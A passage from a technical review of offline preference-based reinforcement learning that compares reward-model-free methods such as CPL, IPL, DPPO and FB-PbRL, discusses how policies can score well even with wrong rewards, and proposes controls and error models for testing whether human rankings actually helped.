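TD3+BC totalled only 124.0 even with the true reward, so the learned reward is probably not the cause of the low scores. When Sestini and colleagues kept TROFI's reward learning but replaced the policy optimiser with IQL, the total rose to 588.3. Scores on the expert logs for the door, the hammer and the ball went from near zero to more than 100. A third algorithm, Fisher-BRC, totalled only 37.9. On the locomotion logs, TD3+BC scored highest with 1,017.5, followed by Fisher-BRC with 981.9 and IQL with 941.3. A good relabelled log can therefore produce a useless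 policy if the optimiser doesn't suit the task.

Sestini and colleagues conclude that most offline algorithms struggle with the Adroit tasks, but their TD3+BC may have failed because of a detail in their implementation, which they wrote from scratch. Tarasov and colleagues' TD3+BC, with Fujimoto and Gu's settings and the true reward, averaged 52.3 per log, which would total about 628. The strength of the cloning baseline is also in doubt. Sestini and colleagues' figure works out at 58.9 per log, while Tarasov and colleagues list 36.7, taken from an earlier publication. By Tarasov and colleagues' figures, offline reinforcement learning beats cloning on Adroit.

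### Why a learned reward sometimes beats the true one

On hopper medium, the policy trained on TROFI's learned reward scored 21 points higher than the one trained on the true reward. The learned reward cannot contain more information about the task than the true reward does, because the reward model learned from a ranking by true return. Sestini and colleagues suggest that some rewards make it easier for the network to learn accurate values. An easily learned reward would matter more offline, because a fixed log doesn't supply new data that can correct poor values, as trial and error does.

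The TROFI paper reports three measures for each of four logs. The first two are correlations between the network's estimate Q(s, a) and the discounted reward that actually followed, one on the training log and the other on expert trajectories. Both use the reward that the network was trained on. The third measure is how often the network valued an expert's action above a random one in the same state. Each cell gives the result for TROFI's reward, then for the true reward.

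| Measure | halfcheetah medium | hopper medium | halfcheetah medium-replay | walker2d medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy score | 55.1 / 48.2 | 80.3 / 59.3 | 45.3 / 44.2 | 76.8 / 83.8 |
| Correlation, training log | 0.56 / 0.14 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| Correlation, expert log | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.19 / 0.36 |
| Expert action valued above random | 0.18 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.10 |

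In the two cases where TROFI's policy was clearly better, its value network did better on all three measures. On walker2d medium, the true reward did better on all three. This pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from only four logs, which don't include hopper and walker2d medium-replay, where the policies' scores differed most. On halfcheetah medium-replay, the true reward gave a much higher correlation on the training log but a slightly worse policy.

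The correlations are an imperfect measure because Q estimates the rewards the trained policy would earn if it took over, while the recorded rewards were earned under the old policy. If the new policy is better, even a perfect value network may not closely match the recorded rewards.

The last row is more troubling. A network that valued actions at random would rank the expert's action above a random one half the time. The best result in that row is 0.26, so even the better networks usually gave the random action a higher value. Extrapolation error would produce this pattern, and the pattern suggests that the good policies depended heavily on the cloning term to keep them away from overvalued actions.

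Sestini and colleagues also applied linear transformations to the true reward on halfcheetah medium, such as multiplying it by a constant, to make it resemble TROFI's. They chose the constants through preliminary experiments. The transformed reward ranks policies in the same order as the original, but training on it produced a better policy. This is good evidence that TROFI's advantage on this log came from the numerical form of its reward rather than a better description of the task.

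It is weaker evidence that more accurate values were responsible, because the transformation could also have changed the balance between the value term and the cloning term. Rewards in this log average about 4.8 per step, so values average about 480, and most of that is a constant that has no bearing on which action is better. A reward centred closer to zero would give the value term much more weight. This can matter a great deal: in Tarasov and colleagues' results, TD3+BC with the true reward and a cloning term one fortieth as strong as the default scored 54.7 on halfcheetah medium, almost the same as TROFI's 55.1. Multiplying the rewards by a constant alone wouldn't change this balance, although it could affect how quickly the value network learns. Repeating the experiment with a fixed λ, adjusted only for the scale of the reward, would help separate the two explanations.

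Hopper medium is harder to explain this way. Adjusting the cloning term raised TD3+BC's score with the true reward only to 60.9, below TROFI's 80.3. ReBRAC reached 102.0 on the same log with the true reward, which suggests that better training of the value network helps there. But falls end hopper's episodes early, so TROFI's reward may also have put more weight on staying upright. The benefit didn't carry over to IQL, which scored 20.7 on hopper medium with TROFI's reward, while Kostrikov and colleagues' IQL scored 66.3 with the true reward.

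A learned reward can also beat the true one simply because the baseline is poor. On halfcheetah's expert log, Shin and colleagues' best learned reward scored 176.4 on a scale where the true reward scores 100. But their policy trained on the true reward earned a return of only 468, so 176.4 corresponds to a return of about 1,040, while D4RL's reference expert earns about 12,100. TROFI's baseline was much stronger, but still not the best result possible with the true reward. On the same twelve logs, ReBRAC totalled 1,114.5 with the true reward and settings that Tarasov and colleagues tuned in the simulator.

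## Learning the policy from rankings without a separate reward model

The procedure described so far treats the reward model's outputs as correct when training the policy. Several methods avoid this by training the policy more directly from the rankings, although most still contain something that resembles a reward.

### Reasons to skip the reward model

A typical system trains up to four networks: a reward model, two value networks and a policy. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* that errors in the reward model pass into the value estimates and then into the policy, which moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. They also varied how long the reward model trained, and found that the policy performed worse when the reward model underfitted from too few steps or overfitted from too many. Choosing the number of steps usually requires held-out labels,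 which are scarce when a person has ranked only a few trajectories.

The learned rewards can also be poor. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on two tasks with a simulated walker, rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model clustered in the middle of the range, and policies based on them earned much less than policies based on the true reward. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mismatch on hopper, where training Preference Transformer on 200 human labels for the medium-replay log led to a policy that kept the hopper standing still.

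Another response is to keep the reward model but retrain it as the policy changes. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a game in which the reward model has to satisfy the rankings and the policy has to maximise the reward. The method doesn't work with a fixed log, because the policy must collect new runs in the environment.

### Weighting the demonstrations

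Giving good actions more weight is one way to improve on plain imitation. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) presents CAIL, which uses a ranking of only 5% of the trajectories to learn a weight for every state-action pair in a set of demonstrations of mixed quality.

CAIL has two objectives. The inner loss measures how badly the learner imitates the weighted demonstrations, and the outer loss measures how badly the outcome agrees with the ranking. With θ for the learner's parameters, w for the weights, and η and κ for step sizes, each round makes three updates:

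1. θ′ = θ − η ∇θ L_inner(θ, w)
2. w ← w − κ ∇w L_outer(θ′)
3. θ ← θ − η ∇θ L_inner(θ, w)

The first update is a trial to see how the current weights would change the learner. The second uses the result to adjust the weights, raising a transition's weight if more weight would have improved agreement with the ranking. The third trains the learner with the new weights.

To compute the outer loss, CAIL needs a score for each ranked trajectory. Zhang and colleagues use AIRL, an imitation algorithm that trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's own behaviour. AIRL converts the discriminator's output into a reward, and CAIL adds up this reward along each trajectory to get its score. If the better of two trajectories scores 3 and the worse one scores 5, the pair adds 2 to the loss. A correctly ordered pair adds nothing.

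CAIL still has a reward function but doesn't fit it in a separate stage. It also needs access to the environment, because the discriminator compares the demonstrations with new runs of the current policy. The general scheme could use other imitation algorithms, including behaviour cloning, but only with an outer loss that can evaluate a cloned policy using a ranking.

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on a simulated reaching arm, a four-legged ant, and a robot arm moving a bottle past an obstacle, both in simulation and on a real robot. The demonstrations ranged from near-optimal runs to failures. CAIL had the highest average return on all four tasks, but its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant on only two, the reaching arm (p ≈ 0.000005) and the real robot arm (p = 0.02). The p-values were 0.14 for the ant and 0.10 for the simulated bottle task.

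Only ten of the reaching task's 200 demonstrations were ranked. T-REX received the same ten and came second. CAIL also learned from the other 190. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ten ranked demonstrations were too few for T-REX to learn a reward that holds in unfamiliar states.

They prove that the outer loss never rises between rounds if, among other conditions, changes that improve imitation also improve agreement with the ranking. Bad demonstrations could violate that condition until their weights have fallen.

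### Applying the preference loss to the policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the reward function altogether. Their method, CPL, starts from the regret account of human judgement. The *advantage* of an action measures how far it falls short of the best one:

adv(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

Here Q* is the value of taking action a and then behaving optimally, and V* is the value of behaving optimally from the start. CPL's regret formula replaces the return in the Bradley–Terry formula with the discounted sum of advantages along each snippet.

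The next step is to assume that the learner also earns a bonus of −α ln π(a|s) at every step, which rewards it for keeping its actions varied. With this bonus, the best policy takes each action with a probability that depends only on its advantage:

π*(a|s) = exp(adv(s, a) / α), or adv(s, a) = α ln π*(a|s).

Substituting this into the regret formula leaves only the policy, with each sum running over one snippet:

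P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Σ_B γᵗ ln π(a|s) − Σ_A γᵗ ln π(a|s)))).

CPL then minimises −ln P, as T-REX does, but adjusts the policy instead of a reward model.

Suppose α = 1, there is no discounting, and each snippet has two steps. If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to B's logged actions and 0.5 and 0.1 to A's, the products are 0.20 for B and 0.05 for A. P is then 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. Training makes B's actions more likely relative to A's.

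If both products were ten times smaller, P would still be 0.8. The loss therefore doesn't stop the policy from moving most of its probability to actions that never occur in the log, which TD3+BC's cloning term helps prevent. Hejna and colleagues address this by multiplying A's sum by a number between 0 and 1. When that number is 0.5, the loss is 0.75 for the original policy and 1.51 for the one with smaller probabilities, so training favours the policy that stays closer to the log.

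CPL avoids the arbitrary additive constant that equal-length snippets leave in a reward model. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which fixes the level of the advantages. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy given unlimited comparisons from people who choose according to the regret formula.

The same substitution works for a ranked list. Let S_k be the discounted sum of α ln π along the snippet in place k, counting from the best. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists, gives the ranking the probability

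∏ₖ exp(S_k) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(S_j).

This approach treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best snippet, then of the best of the rest, and so on. If every snippet is one step long and both snippets in a pair start from the same state, the approach leads to direct preference optimisation, a method for fine-tuning language models.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, using simulated judgements based on regret. With 10,000 separate pairs, CPL beat IQL with a learned reward on five of the six tasks when the input was the robot's state, and the two were about equal on most tasks when the input was camera images. CPL's lead was larger when it learned from every possible pair among 2,500 snippets, which amounts to a full ranking. Training from images took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 hours for IQL with a learned reward. The simulated labels followed the regret formula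 that CPL assumes, which human labels may not follow.

### Using values or distances instead

Inverse preference learning (IPL), from Hejna and Sadigh, keeps the value networks and drops only the reward network. The usual target for Q can be rearranged as

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)],

so the value networks already imply a reward. IPL puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains Q to fit the labels, while an offline algorithm such as IQL updates V and the policy. The additive constant is a serious problem here, because the implied rewards can drift upwards and take the values with them. IPL therefore penalises the square of the implied reward. Without this penalty, its score on hopper's medium-replay log fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

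Direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), from An and colleagues, is closer to CPL but measures distances between actions. If d_B and d_A are the average distances between the policy's actions and those logged in each snippet, the loss is

−ln [ exp(−d_B) / (exp(−d_B) + exp(−λ d_A)) ],

where λ is below 1 to keep the policy near the log. The policy thus moves towards the actions in preferred snippets and away from those in rejected ones. CPL does something similar when its policy is a normal distribution of fixed width, because ln π then falls with the squared distance from the logged action.

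Both losses need labelled snippets, but most of the log is unlabelled. DPPO therefore trains another network to predict which of two snippets a person would prefer, and uses it to label pairs from the whole log. Hejna and colleagues did the same for CPL when they had only a few hundred human labels.

This network doesn't have to divide credit among the steps of a snippet, but it can still be wrong. An and colleagues found that its predictions could change sharply between nearly identical snippets until they added a penalty for such changes. DPPO also turns every prediction into a firm label, so a preference predicted with 51% confidence counts as much as one predicted with 99%.

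### Results with human labels

All three papers tested their methods on human comparisons that Kim and colleagues collected for Preference Transformer, with 100 labels for each medium-expert log and 500 for each medium-replay log. The reward model in this table is a per-step model that Hejna and Sadigh tuned carefully and combined with IQL.

| Log | Reward model | IPL | CPL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
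| hopper medium-replay | 70.2 | 73.6 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| hopper medium-expert | 103.0 | 74.5 | 109.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d medium-replay | 68.8 | 59.9 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 109.1 | 108.5 | 109.2 | 108.6 |
| Average | 87.8 | 79.1 | 84.8 | 85.0 |

The reward model had the highest average on these logs, but Kim and colleagues' own per-step model averaged only 62.4, so careful tuning mattered more than whether the method had a reward model. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 across these four logs and four robot-arm datasets, compared with 8.2 for the reward model.

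All three alternatives did worse than the reward model on walker2d medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest the regret formula may not fit those labels, because one person produced them by following rules planned in advance.

DPPO's strongest results are on the Adroit pen task, where it averaged 75.7 over two logs, compared with 48.0 for Preference Transformer and 52.6 for IQL with the true reward. An and colleagues suspect that value learning works poorly with the robot hand's 24 action dimensions, a problem that DPPO avoids because it has no value function.

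### Learning the structure of the log first

FB-PbRL, from Yang and colleagues, learns how the robot can move through its environment before it uses any preferences. Let M(s, a, x) be the expected number of future visits to state x after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of the action is

Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) r(x).

The visits depend on the policy and the environment, so a computer can learn about them from a log without rewards. M is too large to store, so the *forward–backward* (FB) method approximates it with two networks that each output a vector:

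M(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(x) ρ(x).

Here ρ(x) is the share of the log spent in state x, and z is a vector that specifies which policy the robot follows. Substituting this into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z, where z is the average of B(x) r(x) over the log.

A single vector z, typically with a few hundred numbers, therefore describes the whole task. During pre-training, the computer learns policies for many random values of z. Afterwards, choosing a task only requires choosing z.

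If the rewards were known, the formula would give z directly. FB-PbRL instead averages B over each labelled snippet to get vectors b_B and b_A, and looks for the z that minimises

−ln [ exp(z·b_B) / (exp(z·b_B) + exp(z·b_A)) ].

In two dimensions, suppose b_B = (0.8, 0.6) and b_A = (0, 1). The direction z = (1, 0) gives the preferred snippet, B, a probability of 0.69, while z = (0, 1) gives it 0.40, so fitting this label moves z towards (1, 0). Because z has a fixed length, the preferences determine only its direction.

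This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of the form z·B(x). FB-PbRL still assumes a reward, but instead of training a separate reward network, it fits a reward with far fewer unknowns. Because pre-training has to cover many possible tasks, an optional second stage fine-tunes F, B and the policy around the chosen direction.

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on logs from robots that had explored without any task. They avoided D4RL because policies can do well there even with wrong rewards. They used true returns to label 2,000 pairs of 200-step snippets. Each figure below is the average return on four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

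| Robot | DPPO | LiRE | OPRL | FB-PbRL, direction only | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 313 | 276 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 233 | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 379 | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass in a maze | 16 | 102 | 337 | 69 | 571 |

DPPO does badly here, probably because it can only imitate the better snippets, and aimless exploration produces few good ones. FB-PbRL also depends on what the log covers. Even after fine-tuning, it scored only 6 when the goal was in the maze's bottom-right room, which rarely appears in the log.

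Most of FB-PbRL's lead on cheetah and walker comes from pre-training. When Yang and colleagues kept the FB networks but used a fitted reward model, the averages were 537 for cheetah, 601 for walker and 714 for quadruped. Replacing that reward model with the direct preference loss produced the rest of the improvement.

In a related test on the quadruped task, cutting the labels from 2,000 pairs to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%. With human labels, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two Adroit pen logs, compared with 76.3 and 75.1 for DPPO. On a button-pressing task, it did about as well as LiRE, with a success rate of 71.2% compared with LiRE's 70.0%.

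### When a reward model is still useful

One reason to choose FB-PbRL is that if the goal changes but the robot and the log stay the same, it can reuse its pre-training and needs only new preferences. On the walker tasks, it overtook the strongest competing method after about an hour of fine-tuning.

A reward model is easier to reuse than a policy when the goal stays the same but the controls or the logged data change. A game studio that alters how a character moves could use a state-based reward model like TROFI's to label new recordings, as long as the states still have the same meaning. A policy trained with CPL or DPPO would be tied to the old controls.

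Reward models can sometimes carry over to new tasks too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, train a reward model on labelled tasks and adapt it to related ones without new human labels, even when the robot is different. They report that the method matches or beats methods trained on human labels for the new task. However, it can't rely on logged data alone because it needs trial and error in the new environment.

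Having few labels is a weaker reason to skip the reward model than it may seem. On five Meta-World tasks with 500 labels, Hejna and Sadigh's reward model averaged 44.0% success and IPL 40.7%. With 2,000 labels, IPL led 55.1% to 46.3%. The evidence that FB-PbRL works with few labels is better, but it comes from 200 pairs of snippets, not a ranking of a dozen whole trajectories. CAIL comes closest to that case, with ten ranked trajectories on the reaching task, but it needs access to the environment.

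A reward model is also easier to inspect, because a person can check its predictions along a few runs before training a policy. FB-PbRL allows a similar check because z·B(x) gives each state a number. IPL also implies a reward, but that reward keeps changing during training. With CPL or DPPO, a person can test the preference predictor on held-out labels, but it scores whole snippets and doesn't show which moments raise the score. Finding out what the policy has learned may then require running it on the robot.

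## Checking that the ranking made a difference

A policy trained on a relabelled log can score well even if the ranking contributed nothing. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, and on some logs that is enough for a good score, whatever the rewards are. A high score is therefore evidence that the ranking helped only if a policy trained the same way without the ranking scores much lower.

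### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on D4RL logs with three kinds of wrong reward: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table gives average normalised scores over ten runs for ATAC, an offline algorithm that trains its policy against deliberately pessimistic value estimates.

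| Log | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

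On hopper medium, the policies trained on the three wrong rewards all scored higher than the one trained on the true reward. The negated reward penalises the robot for moving forward and staying upright, yet the policy trained on it stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, more than twice as long as the average logged run. But on halfcheetah medium-expert, training on the wrong rewards cut the score by about half.

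### The survival instinct

Pessimistic algorithms give low values to actions whose consequences aren't in the log. Because values include future rewards, a logged action also gets a low value if it tends to lead to unfamiliar states. The policy therefore learns to stay among the logged states for as long as it can, which Li and colleagues call the *survival instinct*. Behaviour cloning doesn't have this effect, because it copies one action at a time regardless of where the actions lead.

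Enough pessimism about unfamiliar states can keep a policy within the logged states even when the reward is negated. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, so staying among the logged states forever gives a return of −100. If the algorithm assigns unfamiliar states a value of −200, then leaving after t steps gives −100 − 100γᵗ. The return is −200 for leaving at once and about −137 for leaving after 100 steps, so the best choice is never to leave. If the algorithm assigned unfamiliar states a value of only −50, the best choice would be to leave immediately.

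Staying among the logged states leads to good behaviour only if the log covers the right states. Hopper logs stop when the robot falls, so the robot has to keep hopping to stay among the logged states. Longer runs also have higher returns, and on hopper medium the score is almost proportional to run length. With expert logs, the robot can stay among the logged states only by acting like the expert.

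Runs in the medium-replay logs stay upright in many ways, some of them poor, so training requires rewards to distinguish between them. Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't separate good runs from bad ones. This matters most on the medium-expert log, where run quality varies widely.

The survival instinct can also work against the person doing the ranking. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling a log with a different reward cannot easily correct a bias in what the log covers. If nearly all the runs show one style of movement, a ranking that favours another may have little effect.

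### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues prove that a policy trained on wrong rewards can come close to the best possible true return. Their theorem has five main conditions:

- The log covers the states and actions that the best policy would visit.
- The wrong rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough to do well under any reward function that matches the given rewards within the log, even if rewards outside it are very low.
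- The log has a *positive bias*. Among policies that stay within the log, any that does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward falls at most about ε short of the best true return.
- Allowing a tiny chance of leaving the log doesn't greatly increase the wrong reward that a policy can earn.

The trained policy's true return then falls short of the best possible by at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism. The policy also rarely visits states outside the log.

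The positive-bias condition assumes much of the conclusion, because under it, staying within the log leads to good behaviour. The theorem mainly shows that pessimistic algorithms do stay there. Li and colleagues prove this for ATAC and several other algorithms, but not for IQL or TROFI's TD3+BC.

They tuned ATAC separately for each log and each kind of reward, using scores under the true reward to choose the settings. Someone without the true reward couldn't do this, so the table shows what wrong rewards can achieve under favourable conditions.

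When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they also removed the transitions in which hopper or walker2d falls, which complicates comparisons between algorithms. On walker2d medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and all transitions. It scored 2.1 when they removed those transitions and kept the true reward, and 2.0 when they also replaced the reward with zeros. The missing transitions alone can therefore explain the drop. ATAC still scored 86.4 with the true reward and the transitions removed.

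### Choosing tasks where the reward matters

Shin and colleagues looked for benchmarks that could test a learned reward. They trained policies on 17 D4RL logs with the true rewards, with all rewards set to zero, and with every reward replaced by the log's average. Their main results use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates logged actions but gives better ones more weight. When all rewards are zero, the weights are equal and AWR becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

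They measured how much performance depends on the reward with

degradation = (true − best uninformed) / (true − worst uninformed),

setting it to zero if an uninformed score beats the true-reward score. The uninformed scores come from the average reward, zero reward, and what appears to be a random policy. On halfcheetah medium, these scores are 3,984, 3,898 and −286, and the true reward gives 4,096. The degradation is 112/4,382, or 2.5%.

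Shin and colleagues propose using tasks with a degradation of about 20% or more. Five tasks qualified: the small maze (87%), the medium maze (86%), merging traffic (58%), one kitchen task (25%) and halfcheetah with random behaviour (20%). None of the five hopper logs exceeded 1.2%. The reward mattered most when the log contained random behaviour or runs recorded for many different goals.

A low degradation can also mean that the algorithm made poor use of the true reward. Halfcheetah medium-expert's degradation was only 11%, below the threshold, but AWR's return with the true reward was 670, a small fraction of the expert's. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same log, replacing the true reward with zeros lowered ATAC's score by 45 points but raised CQL's from 75.2 to 81.2. A task may depend on the reward with one algorithm but not with another, so the check has to be repeated whenever the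 algorithm changes.

Choi and colleagues built new logs to avoid the problem. For eight Meta-World tasks, they recorded everything a learner did until it succeeded about half the time, then trained IQL on these logs. The average success rate was 86.1% with the true reward, 10.3% with all rewards set to zero, 9.4% with random rewards and 0.3% with negated rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same logs for the same reason.

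Whether the reward makes a difference can depend more on how the log was recorded than on the task. On a box-closing task, IQL trained on Choi and colleagues' log succeeded 93.4% of the time with the true reward and 0.5% with every reward set to zero. On Li and colleagues' log for the same task, it succeeded 58% of the time with the true reward and 54% with zeros. Their log came from a scripted expert, with and without added noise, and its episodes ended on success.

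Some of the results with human labels are weak evidence of how well the methods used those labels. On walker2d medium-expert, the reward model, IPL, CPL and DPPO all scored between 108.5 and 109.2, but Li and colleagues' IQL scored 106.2 on the same log with zero rewards.

### TROFI's controls

Sestini and colleagues ran TD3+BC with a constant reward of 0 and with random rewards between −1 and 1. Over the twelve locomotion logs, the total score was 436.0 with the constant reward and 300.2 with random rewards, compared with 992.0 with the true reward and 1,017.5 for TROFI. The reward mattered in this setting, so TROFI's total is evidence that its rankings were useful.

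But the gap of 556 points probably overstates how much the rankings contributed. The constant reward did worse than behaviour cloning, which totalled 582.6 even though its scores in that comparison were unusually low. On halfcheetah's expert log, the constant reward scored 10.9 and cloning scored 105.2. ATAC scored 92.4 there with zero rewards, so a lack of reward information can't fully explain the constant reward's low score. The three expert logs account for 197 of the 556 points.

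A likely cause is TD3+BC's weight λ, which becomes very large when values are close to zero, as they should be when every reward is zero. If the network's values are random errors of about 0.01, λ is 2.5/0.01 = 250. An error of 0.01 then changes the objective by 2.5, which is enough to pull the policy well away from the logged actions. With a constant reward of 1, values would be near 100, and the same error would change the objective by 0.00025. A constant reward of 1 should be a fairer control for TD3+BC on tasks with fixed-length episodes.

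On hopper and walker2d, a constant reward of 1 carries some information because it rewards the robot for staying upright. It is still worth running as an extra control. If a policy trained from the ranking does no better than one trained on the constant reward, it may have learned nothing from the ranking beyond how to avoid falling.

### A procedure for testing a ranking

The following runs should use the same log, the same policy settings and several random seeds:

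1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Train one with the offline algorithm and a constant reward.
3. Put the ranked trajectories in random order, fit a reward model to this shuffled ranking, and train a policy on its rewards.
4. Do the same with the real ranking.
5. If the true reward is available, train a policy on that too.

A learned reward can help simply through its numerical form, as may have happened on halfcheetah medium. Unlike a constant reward, a shuffled ranking can test for this. A reward model fitted to it has the same network and training procedure as one fitted to the real ranking, but the shuffled order contains no deliberate information about quality.

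One shuffle isn't enough, especially for a short ranking. A random order of twelve trajectories agrees with the original on half the pairs on average, but the standard deviation is 11 percentage points. So about one shuffle in six agrees on more than 60% of pairs, which could be enough to train the reward model to assign higher reward to moving forward. With 50 trajectories, the standard deviation falls to 5 points.

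When the true reward is available, the share of the gap that the ranking recovers is

recovered share = (ranking − constant) / (true − constant),

where each term is the average score of the policies trained that way. A share of 0% means the ranking did no better than a constant reward, and 100% means it did as well as the true reward.

On Choi and colleagues' box-closing task, the gap is 93 points, which is large enough to tell good reward models from bad ones. With 500 questions and the Bradley–Terry formula, training on separate pairs gave a success rate of 10.3%, which recovered 11% of the gap. Ranked lists recovered 24%, and training the reward model on them for longer raised this to 89%.

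The share can exceed 100% because the true reward isn't always the easiest one to learn from. On a button-pressing task, ranked lists with the linear formula gave 79.1% success, compared with 56.3% for the true reward and 1.7% for zeros, so the recovered share is 142%.

The size of the gap matters as much as the share. Sestini and colleagues also tested TROFI in a 3D game, where a character must find its way through a city, ride an elevator, cross a bridge and shoot through a wall to reach a goal. The log contains 200,000 transitions recorded while an earlier policy was trained with a hand-written reward. The table compares the game with halfcheetah medium-expert.

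| | halfcheetah medium-expert | 3D game |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 67.6 | 33.8 |
| Constant reward | 40.0 | 33.1 |
| Random reward | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| True reward | 88.9 | 34.4 |
| TROFI's ranking | 92.5 | 34.5 |
| Gap between constant and true reward | 48.9 | 1.3 |
| Recovered share | 107% | 108% |

The shares of the gap recovered are almost identical, but only the halfcheetah result is good evidence that the ranking made a difference. On halfcheetah, TROFI scored 52.5 points more than the constant reward and 24.9 more than cloning. Even when every trajectory was ranked, instead of the fraction that had worked best, it scored 82.3 and recovered 87% of the gap.

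In the 3D game, cloning recovers 54% of the gap without using any ranking. It remains 0.6 points short of the true reward, whose score has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. Sestini and colleagues conclude from this game that human ranking can effectively replace a complex hand-written reward, but a constant reward replaced it almost as well as the ranking did. They also used this game as one of the two tasks for testing partly swapped rankings.

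The low score for random rewards shows that a bad enough reward can still hurt performance in the game. A good score therefore suggests that the reward model wasn't badly misleading, but it can't show that the ranking was useful.

A real log without rewards has no true-reward baseline, so the recovered share can't be calculated. A person can still record runs from the policies in steps 1 to 4, shuffle them, and rank them without knowing which policy produced which run. If the runs from policies trained on the real ranking don't rank higher than the others, there is no evidence that the ranking helped.

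## Kinds of ranking error and what each does to the learned reward

People make mistakes when they rank trajectories, unlike a program that sorts them by true return. Some mistakes only increase the amount of data needed to learn the right reward. Others cause the reward model to learn the wrong reward, however much data there is.

### Six kinds of error

The table gives an example of each kind for a person who ranks runs of the hopping robot.

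| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Neighbours exchanged | Two runs with returns of 2,900 and 2,950 trade places |
| Random swap | The best run trades places with one from the middle of the list |
| Independent flip | The person presses the wrong key in one comparison out of ten, however obvious the answer |
| Mistake on a near-tie | The person guesses between two similar runs, but never ranks a fall above a full run |
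| Systematic error | The person always ranks upright runs too high because they look careful |
| Different criteria | One person values speed and another values steadiness |

Exchanges and swaps occur in ranked lists, while flips occur when a person labels pairs separately. The other errors can occur either way.

Several of these errors have standard simulated versions. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with artificial "teachers" that compare pairs of clips. The *Oracle* teacher always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Each of the others changes one thing:

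- *Mistake* reverses 10% of the Oracle's answers at random.
- *Stoc* chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs more often on close pairs.
- *Equal* calls a pair a tie if the two totals are close.
- *Skip* gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- *Myopic* gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so the end of a clip counts most.

According to *RIME* (2024), Equal's threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average return, scaled by the clip's share of the episode. For 50-step clips from 1,000-step episodes with an average return of 1,500, two clips count as equal if their total rewards differ by less than 7.5. Equal and Skip withhold a judgement instead of giving a wrong one, and in Lee and colleagues' tests mainly Mistake and Stoc hurt performance.

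### Converting swaps into wrong pairs

Swapping two trajectories that are k places apart in the ranking reverses the order of 2k − 1 pairs. These are the swapped pair itself and the pairs that each swapped trajectory forms with the k − 1 trajectories between them. Swapping neighbours therefore reverses one pair, while swapping trajectories 30 places apart reverses 59.

Two rankings can have the same number of misplaced trajectories but very different numbers of reversed pairs. A list of 100 trajectories contains 4,950 pairs. Swapping 10 separate pairs of neighbours misplaces 20 trajectories and reverses 10 pairs, or 0.2%. Swapping 10 pairs chosen at random, with no trajectory moved twice, also misplaces 20 trajectories but reverses about 633 pairs on average, or 12.8%.

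A general formula covers shuffling as well. Suppose someone picks a random fraction p of a long list and shuffles those trajectories among the places they occupied. The effect on a pair depends on how many of its members moved:

- Neither moved: the order stays the same.
- Both moved: this applies to a share p² of the pairs. Their new order is random, so half of them reverse.
- One moved: this applies to a share 2p(1 − p). The pair reverses if the unmoved trajectory lies between the other's old and new places. Any of these three random places is equally likely to be the middle one, so a third of the pairs reverse.

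The expected pair error rate is therefore

p²/2 + 2p(1 − p)/3 = 2p/3 − p²/6.

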